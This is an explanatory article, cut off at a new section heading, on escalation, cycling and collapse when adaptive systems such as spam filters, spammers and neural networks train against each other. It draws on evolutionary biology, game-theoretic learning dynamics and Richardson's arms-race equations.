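# Escalation, cycling and collapse when adaptive AI systems train against each other

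## What can happen when two systems learn from each other

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to results, whether through retraining, evolution or changes made by the people who run it. When two such systems adapt to each other, so that the success of each depends on the current state of the other, biologists and computer scientists call the process coevolution. Examples include a spam filter and a spammer, a fraud detector and a fraudster, two trading programs on one exchange, and two neural networks that a researcher trains against each other. Such pairs can make each other more capable, cycle through the same behaviours, or stop working, and it is often hard to tell from the outside which is happening.

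### One catch rate, several histories

Take a mail provider that retrains its filter every week on the spam that got through, and a spammer who rewrites the messages every week after seeing which ones arrived. Suppose that the filter catches 95% of spam today and caught 95% two years ago. (The figures are invented.)

Both sides may have improved greatly in between. If so, today's filter would catch nearly all of the spam from two years ago, and the old filter would miss most of today's spam.

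The two sides may instead be repeating the same tactics in a cycle. The spammer disguises words, writing a zero for an "o", until the filter learns the disguises. The spammer then moves the text into pictures. The filter learns to read pictures, and the engineers delete the old word rules, which now only slow it down. So the spammer goes back to disguised words. If the filter catches up within days of each switch, the monthly figure hardly moves, and neither side has made a lasting gain.

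Another possibility is that neither the spammer nor the filter changed. If the spammer sent the same messages and the filter kept the same rules, any version of the filter from those two years would score 95% on mail from any week.

The catch rate cannot distinguish these histories, because both systems may be changing. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004), a study of how to detect cycling in simulated evolution, calls graphs of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" for this purpose, because they don't show whether a system is progressing, cycling or drifting at random. It can help to test each system against opponents from earlier and later generations, which is easy in a simulation because the researcher can save every generation and replay it. Biologists do something similar with hosts and parasites in "time-shift experiments". *The potential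 for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a study of single-celled hosts and their parasites, describes these experiments as the most direct way to tell an arms race from a cycle.

### Escalation, cycling and collapse

Escalation means that both sides keep getting better, as measured against opponents from outside the contest. Without this outside test, a pair that had only grown used to each other would count as escalating. Escalation is "runaway" when nothing in the system slows it down.

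In cycling, the two sides abandon strategies and later rediscover them, so each step beats the current opponent without lasting gain. Cycling depends on intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007), a thesis on progress in natural and artificial evolution, describes a four-step version for two sides. In the spam example, the word filter stops disguised words, picture spam gets past the word filter, the picture filter stops picture spam, and disguised words get past the picture filter.

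Cartlidge and Bullock observed this in one of the simplest possible settings. They evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other, where each player's genes set how often it chose each move. When one population leaned towards paper, selection favoured scissors in the other, which then favoured rock in the first, and so on. The system returned to its starting point about every 40 generations. The best policy for either side was to play all three moves equally often, but whenever one population departed from it, selection favoured a departure in the other.

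Intransitivity can do harm even if no strategy ever returns. Miconi points out that adaptations to current opponents may be useless against later ones, so that two populations keep adjusting to each other without ever gaining in general ability.

Collapse covers three failures that have little in common except that something stops working.

One possible outcome is that the systems lose the signal they learn from. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this disengagement. One population outperforms the other so thoroughly that results no longer distinguish better individuals from worse, so selection stops and the population drifts. For example, if a filter blocks all thousand variants of a spammer's message, the spammer can't tell which variants, if any, came closer to getting through. Whether disengagement happens depends heavily on how the contest is scored. Miconi never saw it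 in experiments with simulated fighting and box-grabbing creatures, because those contests gave graded scores, so even a hopeless loser could do slightly less badly.

Another possible outcome is loss of variety, in which a population or a model narrows to a few strategies. In neural networks this is usually called mode collapse. A successful strategy can cause this by displacing the others. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, reports that arms races generally leave the bacteria less diverse, as each better-defended type builds on the last and displaces the rest. Cycling can have the opposite effect. In *Running with the Red Queen*, a 2014 review of biological conflict, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues note that when parasites keep adapting to whichever host type is common, rare types gain an advantage and the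 population stays varied. So cycling that looks like wasted effort may preserve variety needed for later responses.

The last outcome is breakdown of the shared environment, which can happen even when both learners work exactly as designed. If spam and overly strict filtering together made e-mail so unreliable that people gave it up, the filter and the spammer would both lose. Similarly, a parasite can wipe out its host species and go extinct with it. A zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss, comes close to describing the contest over a single message, but it cannot represent an outcome in which both sides lose.

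Some pairs of systems instead settle into what Cartlidge calls a mediocre stable state, a poor level of play that neither side is under pressure to leave.

### The Red Queen

The best-known idea about mutual adaptation came from the fossil record. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that the members of a given group of organisms die out at a constant rate, however long they have existed. Van Valen later restated this in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, writing that the probability of extinction differs from group to group but stays constant within nearly every ecologically uniform group for which data exist. This was odd, because if species accumulate useful adaptations, old ones should be safer than new ones.

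Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. When one species improves, life gets harder for its competitors, predators, prey or parasites. They adapt in response, and the advantage wears away. Van Valen named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in place.

The fossil law has held up less well than its explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, report that older marine genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. They attribute this to sorting, in which fragile genera disappear early and robust ones remain. But Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, argues that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible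 with higher extinction rates among young species, partly because of such sorting.

Only a narrow part of Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis is useful for understanding learning machines, namely that both sides can keep changing while their relative success stays constant. The hypothesis leaves room for long-term gains in ability because, as Miconi stresses, Van Valen took "staying at the same place" to mean staying alive. Biologists no longer use the term consistently. Some reserve "Red Queen" for cycling and contrast it with arms races, while Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, observe that the name covers both unbounded escalation and oscillation. They also list Van Valen's assumption that evolution is zero-sum among the hypothesis's controversial parts.

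### How arms races end

*Arms races between and within species*, a 1979 paper by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, describes an arms race as adaptation and counter-adaptation that may become an "unstable runaway escalation". Dawkins and Krebs saw no general reason for modern predators to catch a larger share of modern prey than their ancestors caught of ancient prey 40 or 50 million years ago. But if predators and prey had been in an arms race, modern predators might massacre the ancient prey. The paper then gives four ways in which a race can end.

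- **One side drives the other to extinction.** Computer experiments usually keep both populations at a fixed size, so nothing dies out, and the counterpart is disengagement.
- **One side reaches its optimum and keeps the other from reaching its own.** A spammer who could write messages identical to a real shop's would leave a filter that reads only the text with nothing more to learn.
- **Both sides reach a mutual local optimum.** Dawkins and Krebs's example is flowers and bees, which do well out of the arrangement. A mediocre stable state is the unhappy version.
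- **The race has no stable end and cycles.**

Escalation eventually ends, and the same pair of systems may then start to cycle, so a forecast that names only one outcome may be right for a different period from the one it was meant to cover. Brockhurst and colleagues describe this sequence in a laboratory study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that attacks it. Resistance and infectivity rose together for a long time, then types began to replace one another with no further gain in either trait, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacterium's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more from the start, the same two organisms fluctuated without a prior arms race. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports that early attempts to evolve competing robots also began with true progress and then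 fell into cycles.

Brockhurst and colleagues also link the outcome to how a contest is decided. When the larger value on a single scale wins, both sides gain by increasing their own value. The camellia, for example, evolves a thicker fruit wall, and the weevil that feeds on it evolves a longer snout. When the attacker has to match the victim's particular type, there is no such scale to escalate along, and fluctuation is more likely. Spam involves both kinds of contest, since spammers can send more messages, which is a contest of amounts, or disguise words, which is a contest of matching.

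Dawkins and Krebs's "life-dinner principle" holds that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal, so selection is stronger on the rabbit. Spammers may likewise be under more pressure to adapt than email providers, because a spammer whose messages never arrive earns nothing, while a provider that lets a few through only annoys some customers.

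### Three meanings of progress

In a contest, "better" has meaning only relative to a specified set of opponents. Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against all the opponents met so far, and global progress is improvement against every possible opponent.

Suppose there are ten possible spam tactics. Spammers have used tactics 1 and 2 and are now using tactic 3. The provider has an old filter and three candidates to replace it.

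| Filter | Tactics caught | Current tactic (3) | Tactics used so far (1–3) | All ten tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| Candidate A | 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| Candidate B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Candidate C | 1 to 6 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |

Every candidate makes local progress. Candidate A is worse than the old filter against past spam, and a provider that keeps choosing filters like it is heading for a cycle. Candidate B's weakness is harder to notice, because it has a perfect record against everything spammers have ever sent but is worse than the old filter against what they might send next. Miconi cites robot experiments with a similar problem, in which training against an archive, a store of past opponents, made progress steadier but sometimes left the robots weaker against opponents they had not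 faced.

Selection and retraining directly produce local progress, but historical or global progress needs a further cause. In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, Miconi (2009) criticizes early researchers in the field for assuming that one kind of progress would lead to the next. He compares confusing historical with global progress to the familiar machine learning mistake of testing a model on its own training data.

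In practice, nobody can fill in the last column, because that would require a list of opponents that do not exist yet. Researchers estimate it instead, for example by using opponents from separate runs of the same experiment. They also have to choose how to combine the results against different opponents. Miconi imagines a player that beats everyone except one opponent, which loses to everyone else. That opponent is "better" head to head, but hardly anyone would want training to end up with it.

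### Direct and loose coupling

When two learners train against each other in one laboratory, each update to one immediately changes the problem the other trains on, and this cycle can repeat thousands of times a day. The researcher can observe both learners, save old versions, change the scoring, or freeze one learner while the other keeps training.

A deployed filter and a real spammer are coupled much more loosely. The filter's owner has to notice a new tactic, collect examples, retrain the filter, and check that ordinary mail still gets through, all of which takes time. The spammer sees little more than whether messages arrive or customers respond, and has to decide whether a new tool is worth its price. Both sides also have strong reasons to hide what they know from each other.

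Outcomes change when the two systems are only loosely coupled. A learner that loses every round in a laboratory drifts, but a spammer who does the same can quit, buy a better tool or attack a weaker provider. Similarly, Brockhurst and colleagues note that parasites often move to new hosts, so any one pair of enemies coevolves only for a while. Delay can slow a race down, but it can also leave each side responding to a move that the other has already given up. Results from direct training therefore do not transfer to deployed systems unless both sides receive the same feedback as in training.

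Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A mathematical model can prove that cycling or runaway growth follows from given assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold in any particular market or network. Simulated evolution and experiments with neural networks can establish causes, because a researcher can repeat a contest with one thing changed, but they establish them only for the task and learning method tested. Experiments with language models allow the same control and use systems closer to those that companies deploy, but their results depend heavily on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. Records of spam, fraud and automated markets show what happened when real money was at stake, but they consist largely of catch rates and losses. To work out from these records whether either side was getting better, researchers need old opponents, outside tests or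 a sudden change in the rules.

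## Game theory: why two learners can circle without improving

Game theory describes a contest by listing each side's strategies and what each side earns from every pairing of them. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players are at equilibrium when both play all three moves equally often. Two learners that keep correcting their mistakes often circle the equilibrium, or even move away from it, instead of reaching it. This can happen even when each side controls only one number.

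### A game with one number on each side

Suppose a spammer can either disguise words or put the text in pictures, and the filter has time to check each message for only one of these tricks. The spammer uses pictures in a fraction ½ + x of messages, and the filter checks a fraction ½ + y of messages for pictures. The filter then catches ½ + 2xy of the spam, so the spammer adjusts x to lower xy, and the filter adjusts y to raise it. At equilibrium, x and y are both zero, and the filter catches half the spam.

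Each side now repeatedly takes a small step that improves its result against the other's current strategy. With a step size η, x becomes x − ηy, and y becomes y + ηx. When the filter looks mostly for pictures, the spammer moves towards disguised words. The filter follows, and the spammer moves back towards pictures.

Squaring and adding the new values shows how far the pair is from equilibrium. The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

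(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

So every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium, whatever the step size. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. The pair completes a loop in about 63 steps, and each loop is about 37% wider than the last. Since shares can't fall below zero or exceed one, the spiral would eventually hit those limits, and the spammer would swing between all pictures and all words.

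Smaller steps weaken the effect. With η = 0.01, the pair needs 1,000 steps to travel as far round, and the distance from the origin grows by only 5%. If both sides adjust continuously, x² + y² stays constant and the path is a closed loop. Each step improves a learner's result against its current opponent, but these gains don't add up to overall improvement.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analysed several changes to the updates, because the simplest linear version of a generative adversarial network (two neural networks that train against each other) is a game of this kind. In one, the sides take turns, so the filter responds to the spammer's new position instead of the old one, and the path stays on an ellipse that is almost a circle. In another, called extrapolation, each side works out where both would be after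 an ordinary step, checks which direction would help it there, and moves in that direction from its actual position. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, so the pair spirals inwards.

"Optimistic" updates get a similar result with less computation by assuming the opponent's latest movement will continue. The spammer's x becomes x − 2ηy + η × (the previous y), and the filter does the equivalent. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) explains that the failure of ordinary steps in games like this one motivated such methods. But according to a theorem in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022), steps larger than about 0.58 in the xy game can prevent the optimistic version from converging.

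The table compares the rules for a pair that starts at distance 1 with η = 0.1.

| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps | Average position over time |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides move at once | 1.64 | Spirals outwards |
| The sides take turns | Between 0.97 and 1.03 | Approaches equilibrium |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | Approaches equilibrium |
| Optimistic updates | 0.61 | Approaches equilibrium |

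A researcher who trains both learners can choose both update rules, but a mail provider controls only its own. If only one side updates optimistically, the inward and outward effects roughly cancel, and the pair keeps circling. The provider could instead split its checks evenly and stop adjusting. It would then catch half the spam whatever the spammer did, but it would need to know where the equilibrium was, and it could not exploit a spammer who favored one tactic.

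### Rock, paper and scissors in a population

The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, describes a population whose members play one another. The share of each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, and suppose that a win earns 1, a loss costs c, and a tie earns nothing. If m is the average payoff, the shares change at these rates:

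- Rock: r × [(s − cp) − m]
- Paper: p × [(r − cs) − m]
- Scissors: s × [(p − cr) − m]

In a population with 60% paper and 20% each of rock and scissors, and with c = 1, scissors earns 0.4, paper earns 0 and rock earns −0.4. So scissors spreads, which starts the cycle.

Whether the swings grow depends on c. The product r × p × s measures how balanced the population is. It is largest when each share is a third and falls to zero when any strategy disappears. From the three rates above, its own proportional growth rate works out as

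(1 − c) × [1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

The square bracket is positive unless all three shares are equal. So when a win adds more than a loss subtracts (c below 1), the product rises and the population spirals in to equal shares. When a win adds less, the population spirals out towards near-total dominance by one strategy after another. If the two amounts are equal, the game is zero-sum and the population orbits forever. When the payoffs differ from move to move, play converges if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses, according to a theorem that *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) takes from Hofbauer and Sigmund.

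These results assume an infinite population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that in a finite population, chance also pushes the shares outwards, so even the zero-sum orbits widen until a strategy dies out. When c is below 1, the outcome depends on whether the population exceeds a critical size of 2 + 42/(w(1 − c)), where w is the strength of selection. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the critical size is 842 individuals. A smaller population tends to lose strategies even though the payoffs push the shares towards balance, so cycling can lead to collapse through the loss of variety.

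Two separate learners behave somewhat differently from one population. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) shows that if the two players' payoffs from a tie add up to less than zero, a cycle in which they take turns winning attracts nearly all play that starts close to it.

### Why the average settles when play does not

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that circling occurs across a broad family of learning methods called "follow the regularized leader", which includes the replicator equation. Each learner keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned. It favours the strategies with the highest totals, while a penalty stops it from relying on only one. When two such learners play a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, they return arbitrarily close to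 their starting point infinitely often, for almost any starting point.

The proof uses two properties of the motion. First, a cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between running totals, changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, as x² + y² does in the continuous spam game, and this keeps the paths within bounds. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with both properties keeps returning to where it began. This holds for the two learners even if they use different penalties, and it extends to networks of competitors.

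If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the learners first abandon the strategies that appear in no equilibrium and then circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side plays one fixed strategy. So the learners can make a one-off gain before they start cycling, which may partly explain why early robot experiments began with true progress and then fell into cycles.

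Yet the average of play over time approaches equilibrium. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, by playing the best single strategy for the whole period. For continuous learning of this kind, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret shrinks in proportion to one over the elapsed time. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' actual earnings cancel when their regrets are added, leaving the total that both could gain by changing strategy against each other's average play. This total shrinks as the regrets do, which is what it means for the averages to approach equilibrium.

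A spammer who sends only pictures in June and only disguised words in July plays the equilibrium of the spam game on average, but the filter faces only one tactic at a time. The yearly figures alone would make the contest look settled. Mertikopoulos and colleagues make the same point about theory, that learners can have low regret whether they converge or cycle. A learner benefits from averaging only if it deploys the average, for example by choosing at random among saved versions of itself. Averaging also requires the path to stay bounded, and when both sides of the xy game move at once, even the average spirals outwards.

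### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most contests combine skill with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that any zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same pool of strategies splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the result is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out over the pool.

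*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with preferences, gives a simple recipe for the split and proves that it is unique. A player's rating is its average result against the whole pool, and whatever the ratings fail to explain is cyclic. Suppose that three poker programs get the following average results against each other. (The figures are invented.)

| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
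|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| B against C | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C against A | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Program A has a rating of 2, while B and C both have −1. The results contain no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. But because B and C have equal ratings, B's win over C is entirely cyclic, and a developer who replaced C with B because of that win would gain nothing against the pool as a whole. The ratings depend on which programs are in the pool. If most programs played like C, B would rate higher than C.

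Two learners can escalate only in the transitive part of a game. The contest between the camellia and the weevil is almost entirely transitive, while matching contests are mostly cyclic.

Self-play, in which a model trains against itself or its earlier versions, works well when a game is mostly transitive. It keeps supplying evenly matched opponents, and a learner gains little from a one-sided contest. Under the Elo system used in chess, where the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, a learner that wins 99% of its games gets a training signal about 1/25 as strong as in an even match. But as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails completely in their "disc game", where players are points in a disc and each beats the players up to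 half a turn ahead of it. A learner that takes small steps to beat its current self follows the same kind of path as the xy pair, and its average result against the pool is zero wherever it goes.

The researchers also tested self-play in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Self-play did worse than three methods that trained a population of players when it was judged only by the last player it produced. When the researchers kept every player that self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three. This suggests that self-play had found useful strategies that its last player no longer used.

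### The spinning top

How cyclic a game is may depend on the players' skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the strategies of games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many middling strategies counter one another, and narrows at both ends because there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play extremely well.

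"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy has its own number, which it encodes in its first moves by placing stones on one half of the board. It reads the opponent's number from the other half, then plays to win or to lose according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof shows that very long cycles exist in the game but doesn't show how often learners enter them.

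Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly from search programs of varying strength. They computed the equilibrium mixture for the whole set, removed the strategies in it as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. In all nine games that people actually play, such as Connect Four and small-board Go, the middle layers contained the most strategies. They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but nearly all populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategies.

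Human games show the same shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used records of over a billion online chess games and found that cycles were most common at middling ratings, between about 1300 and 1700, where most players also get stuck. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles hold players back, but their evidence is a correlation, and players may stop improving at that level for other reasons, such as lack of time.

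If a contest is shaped like a spinning top, a large and varied enough population can get through the cycling and go on improving until it nears the highest skill levels, where there is little room left to cycle. It is doubtful that spam or fraud has this shape. People keep playing games that reward practice and allow many styles, but spam and fraud were not selected for those qualities. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling. In Blotto, which theorists invented, the layers keep widening as skill increases, because a good player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins. A fraud team that divides its investigators among types of payment has a problem much more like Blotto than like chess.

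### Keeping an equilibrium after finding it

A search can also find an equilibrium and then lose it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) gives conditions under which coevolutionary algorithms, which score candidates by contests with other evolving candidates, keep the equilibrium they find. The guarantees cover strict equilibria, in which either side does worse if it alone changes strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium, because its equilibrium is an even mixture of the three moves, and every move does equally well against that mixture.

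Benford and Lehre studied algorithms that keep two populations and fill each new generation with mutated copies of selected pairs. Selection multiplies the equilibrium strategies, while mutation destroys some of the copies. They call an algorithm stable if, once equilibrium pairs reach a given fraction of all possible pairs, they almost certainly stay at or above that fraction for a time that grows exponentially with the population size.

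An algorithm that chooses between two sampled pairs at a time has a precise stability threshold in games with a single strict equilibrium. If equilibrium pairs make up 9/16 of all pairs, stability is certain when mutation leaves a pair unchanged with a probability above 64/81. If both populations mutate at the same rate, this means that mutation may alter fewer than one individual in nine. At higher rates, the algorithm loses the equilibrium in some games, even though either side would lower its own payoff by departing from it.

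Benford and Lehre tested their bounds on three games by placing the known equilibrium in populations of 10,000, and the boundary between keeping and losing it was consistent with the theory. The guarantees do not cover the moment when a population first finds the equilibrium, when there may be only one copy. A low mutation rate can also slow the search for an equilibrium.

The choice of opponents strongly affects the search for a better strategy. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, studied a game of n successive challenges in which a wrong answer hands the advantage to the other player. They proved that a coevolving population very probably finds a perfect strategy after a number of games that grows roughly as n². A learner that practises only against random opponents needs exponentially many games, because an early mistake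 hardly matters when the opponent will almost certainly make one later and hand the advantage back. In this game, mutual adaptation produces escalation until one strategy can no longer be improved.

### When the game itself changes

Most of these theorems assume that the rules stay fixed. The recurrence theorem, for example, relies on a quantity that stays constant only while the payoffs do. If a mail provider buys software that recognises pictures more easily, the equilibrium moves, and the two sides start to circle the new one at a distance that depends on where they were when the software arrived. A provider that changes its rules often may therefore never see the same cycle twice, even if each set of rules would produce one.

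The theorem also assumes that learners see what all their strategies would have earned, including the ones they didn't use. They don't need to know the rules, or even that they are playing a game. But a spammer who sent only pictures last week doesn't know how disguised words would have done, and has to send some to find out. Delay also causes trouble, because it acts like a larger step in the xy game and pushes the pair outwards.

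The least realistic assumption is that nobody invents anything. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is useless, because they don't know about scissors, which rock beats. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems inferior may always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, so results from a finite set of players cannot establish that a contest is transitive. This is a reason to keep old filter rules that now seem pointless. An invention can also end a cycle. If a filter checked every message for both tricks, the spammer would gain nothing by switching between them, but adjusting x and y cannot produce that filter.

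## Models of escalation: reaction, cost and limits

In the spam game, each side chose between two tactics and always put in the same effort. Real opponents also decide how much effort to put in, and when one does more, the other has a reason to follow. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, developed the best-known model of this process. He began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

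### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the armaments of two countries. Richardson supposed that they change over time t at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure restraint. Arms are expensive and tiring to keep up, so the more a country has, the more slowly it adds to them.
- g and h are grievances, which push a country to arm whatever the other one has. They are negative if the country is content.

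For spam, x could be the spammer's monthly effort and y the mail provider's.

Suppose y rises by one unit and stays there. Since x stops changing when ax = ky + g, it ends up k/a units higher. Each of those units then raises y by another l/b, so each round of reactions multiplies the previous increase in y by kl/ab. The increases shrink and effort settles if kl is less than ab, but they get larger and effort grows without limit if kl is greater.

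In fact both sides adjust all the time and not in rounds, but the exact solution gives the same condition. Setting both rates to zero gives the levels at which neither side changes:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

As *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, shows, the distance from these levels is a sum of two exponential terms. Their growth rates λ solve

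λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

The two solutions are real numbers that add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab exceeds kl, both are negative and any disturbance dies away. If kl exceeds ab, one is positive, and the term containing it eventually dominates.

If a = b = g = h = 1 and both sides start from zero, each side settles at 1.9/0.19 = 10 when k = l = 0.9. When k = l = 1.1, the two equations reduce to dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, so effort eventually grows at a rate of 0.1 and doubles about every 7 time units.

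| Time | Effort of each side, k = l = 0.9 | Effort of each side, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

An observer at time 1 could hardly tell the two cases apart. Near the threshold, telling them apart takes much longer. With k = 1.1 and l = 0.9, the pair settles at 210 and 190, but takes about 140 time units to close half of the remaining distance to those levels. Anyone who watched for less time would probably mistake it for a runaway.

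Because the condition depends on products, one side can stop a race alone. If the spammer keeps k = 1.1 but the provider cuts l to 0.5, their efforts settle at 4.7 and 3.3. Grievances change where effort settles, but not whether it settles. In the runaway case, two contented countries (g = h = −1) will still race if both start above 10, but will disarm if both start below it. Richardson suspected that defensiveness caused much of what people blamed on aggression.

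Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of the other's arsenal. That version always settles, because neither side wants more than its opponent has. So a runaway arms race needs at least one side that aims to stay ahead, as Britain did before 1914 with its policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

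### The evidence from military budgets

Richardson tested the equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. For simplicity, Richardson assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients. The yearly growth of the total should then rise linearly with the total, with a slope of k − a. The points lay close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which is well into the runaway range.

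But there were only four data points, and other causes would have produced the same line. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that spending can also grow exponentially because of a country's own military industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Later studies used longer records but still found little evidence of stable Richardson equations. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

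The same problem would arise with spam. If spending on spam and on filters both doubled, each increase might have caused the other, or growth in the number of people with e-mail accounts might have caused both.

### What the equations leave out

The equations track effort, not ability. Smith points out that military spending is an input, and that countries differ in how much capability they get for it. A provider that hired twice as many people every year to sort mail by hand could be in a runaway without its filter getting any better, but a filter that learns from users' spam reports may improve at no extra cost.

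Returns on effort usually diminish. Suppose that four times the effort produces only twice the ability, and that each side sets its effort in response to the other's ability, so that ky becomes k√y. With k = l = 1.1, each side's effort settles at about 2.9. But if each side insists on having 10% more ability than the other, it needs 21% more effort, and the race continues, with effort growing twice as fast as ability. Diminishing returns therefore stop a race only if the opponents are willing to fall behind.

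Returns can also increase, for example when an attack takes a lot of work to write and almost none to copy. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that increasing returns can create several equilibria, so that an agreement might move both sides from a high level of arms to a low one. Increasing returns also strengthen whichever side is ahead in a technology, which gives the weaker side a reason to switch to a different one.

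Budgets end a runaway more simply. If the spammer in the k = l = 1.1 case can't spend more than 50, the provider levels off at 1.1 × 50 + 1 = 56, even if it could spend more. The number of opponents matters too. With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.6, a provider that reacts to the combined effort of several spammers levels off if there are one or two of them. With three, the whole group escalates without limit, because 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is more than 1.

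The effect of delay depends on what arrives late. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that each side responds late both to its opponent's arms and to its own costs. Their formula for the longest delay at which the pair still settles is

π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)],

which comes to about 0.83 time units when a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.9. To see why, subtract one of Richardson's equations from the other. The gap between the two sides closes at 1.9 times its size, but with delay, this is the size it had some time ago. Both sides therefore go on correcting a gap that has already closed. Beyond the critical delay, each overshoot is larger than the last, and two opponents who would have settled at 10 swing in opposite directions instead.

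If each side responds to its own costs at once and only its reaction to the opponent is late, a pair with ab greater than kl settles however long the delay. Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that there is a reaction time beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides want it, is therefore too strong as a general rule. In the k = l = 1.1 case, a late reaction even slows escalation, with a delay of one time unit lengthening the doubling time from about 7 units to about 14. So a provider can tolerate late information about spammers more easily than late information about the damage its own filter does.

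Inventions change the coefficients. Suppose that k = l = 0.9 and b = 1, and a new tool makes effort easier for the spammer to sustain, so that a falls from 1 to 0.8. Then ab falls from 1 to 0.80, just below kl at 0.81, and a contest that had been stable for years slowly starts to escalate without limit. An invention can also end a race if the other side cannot counter it.

### How cost turns escalation into cycling

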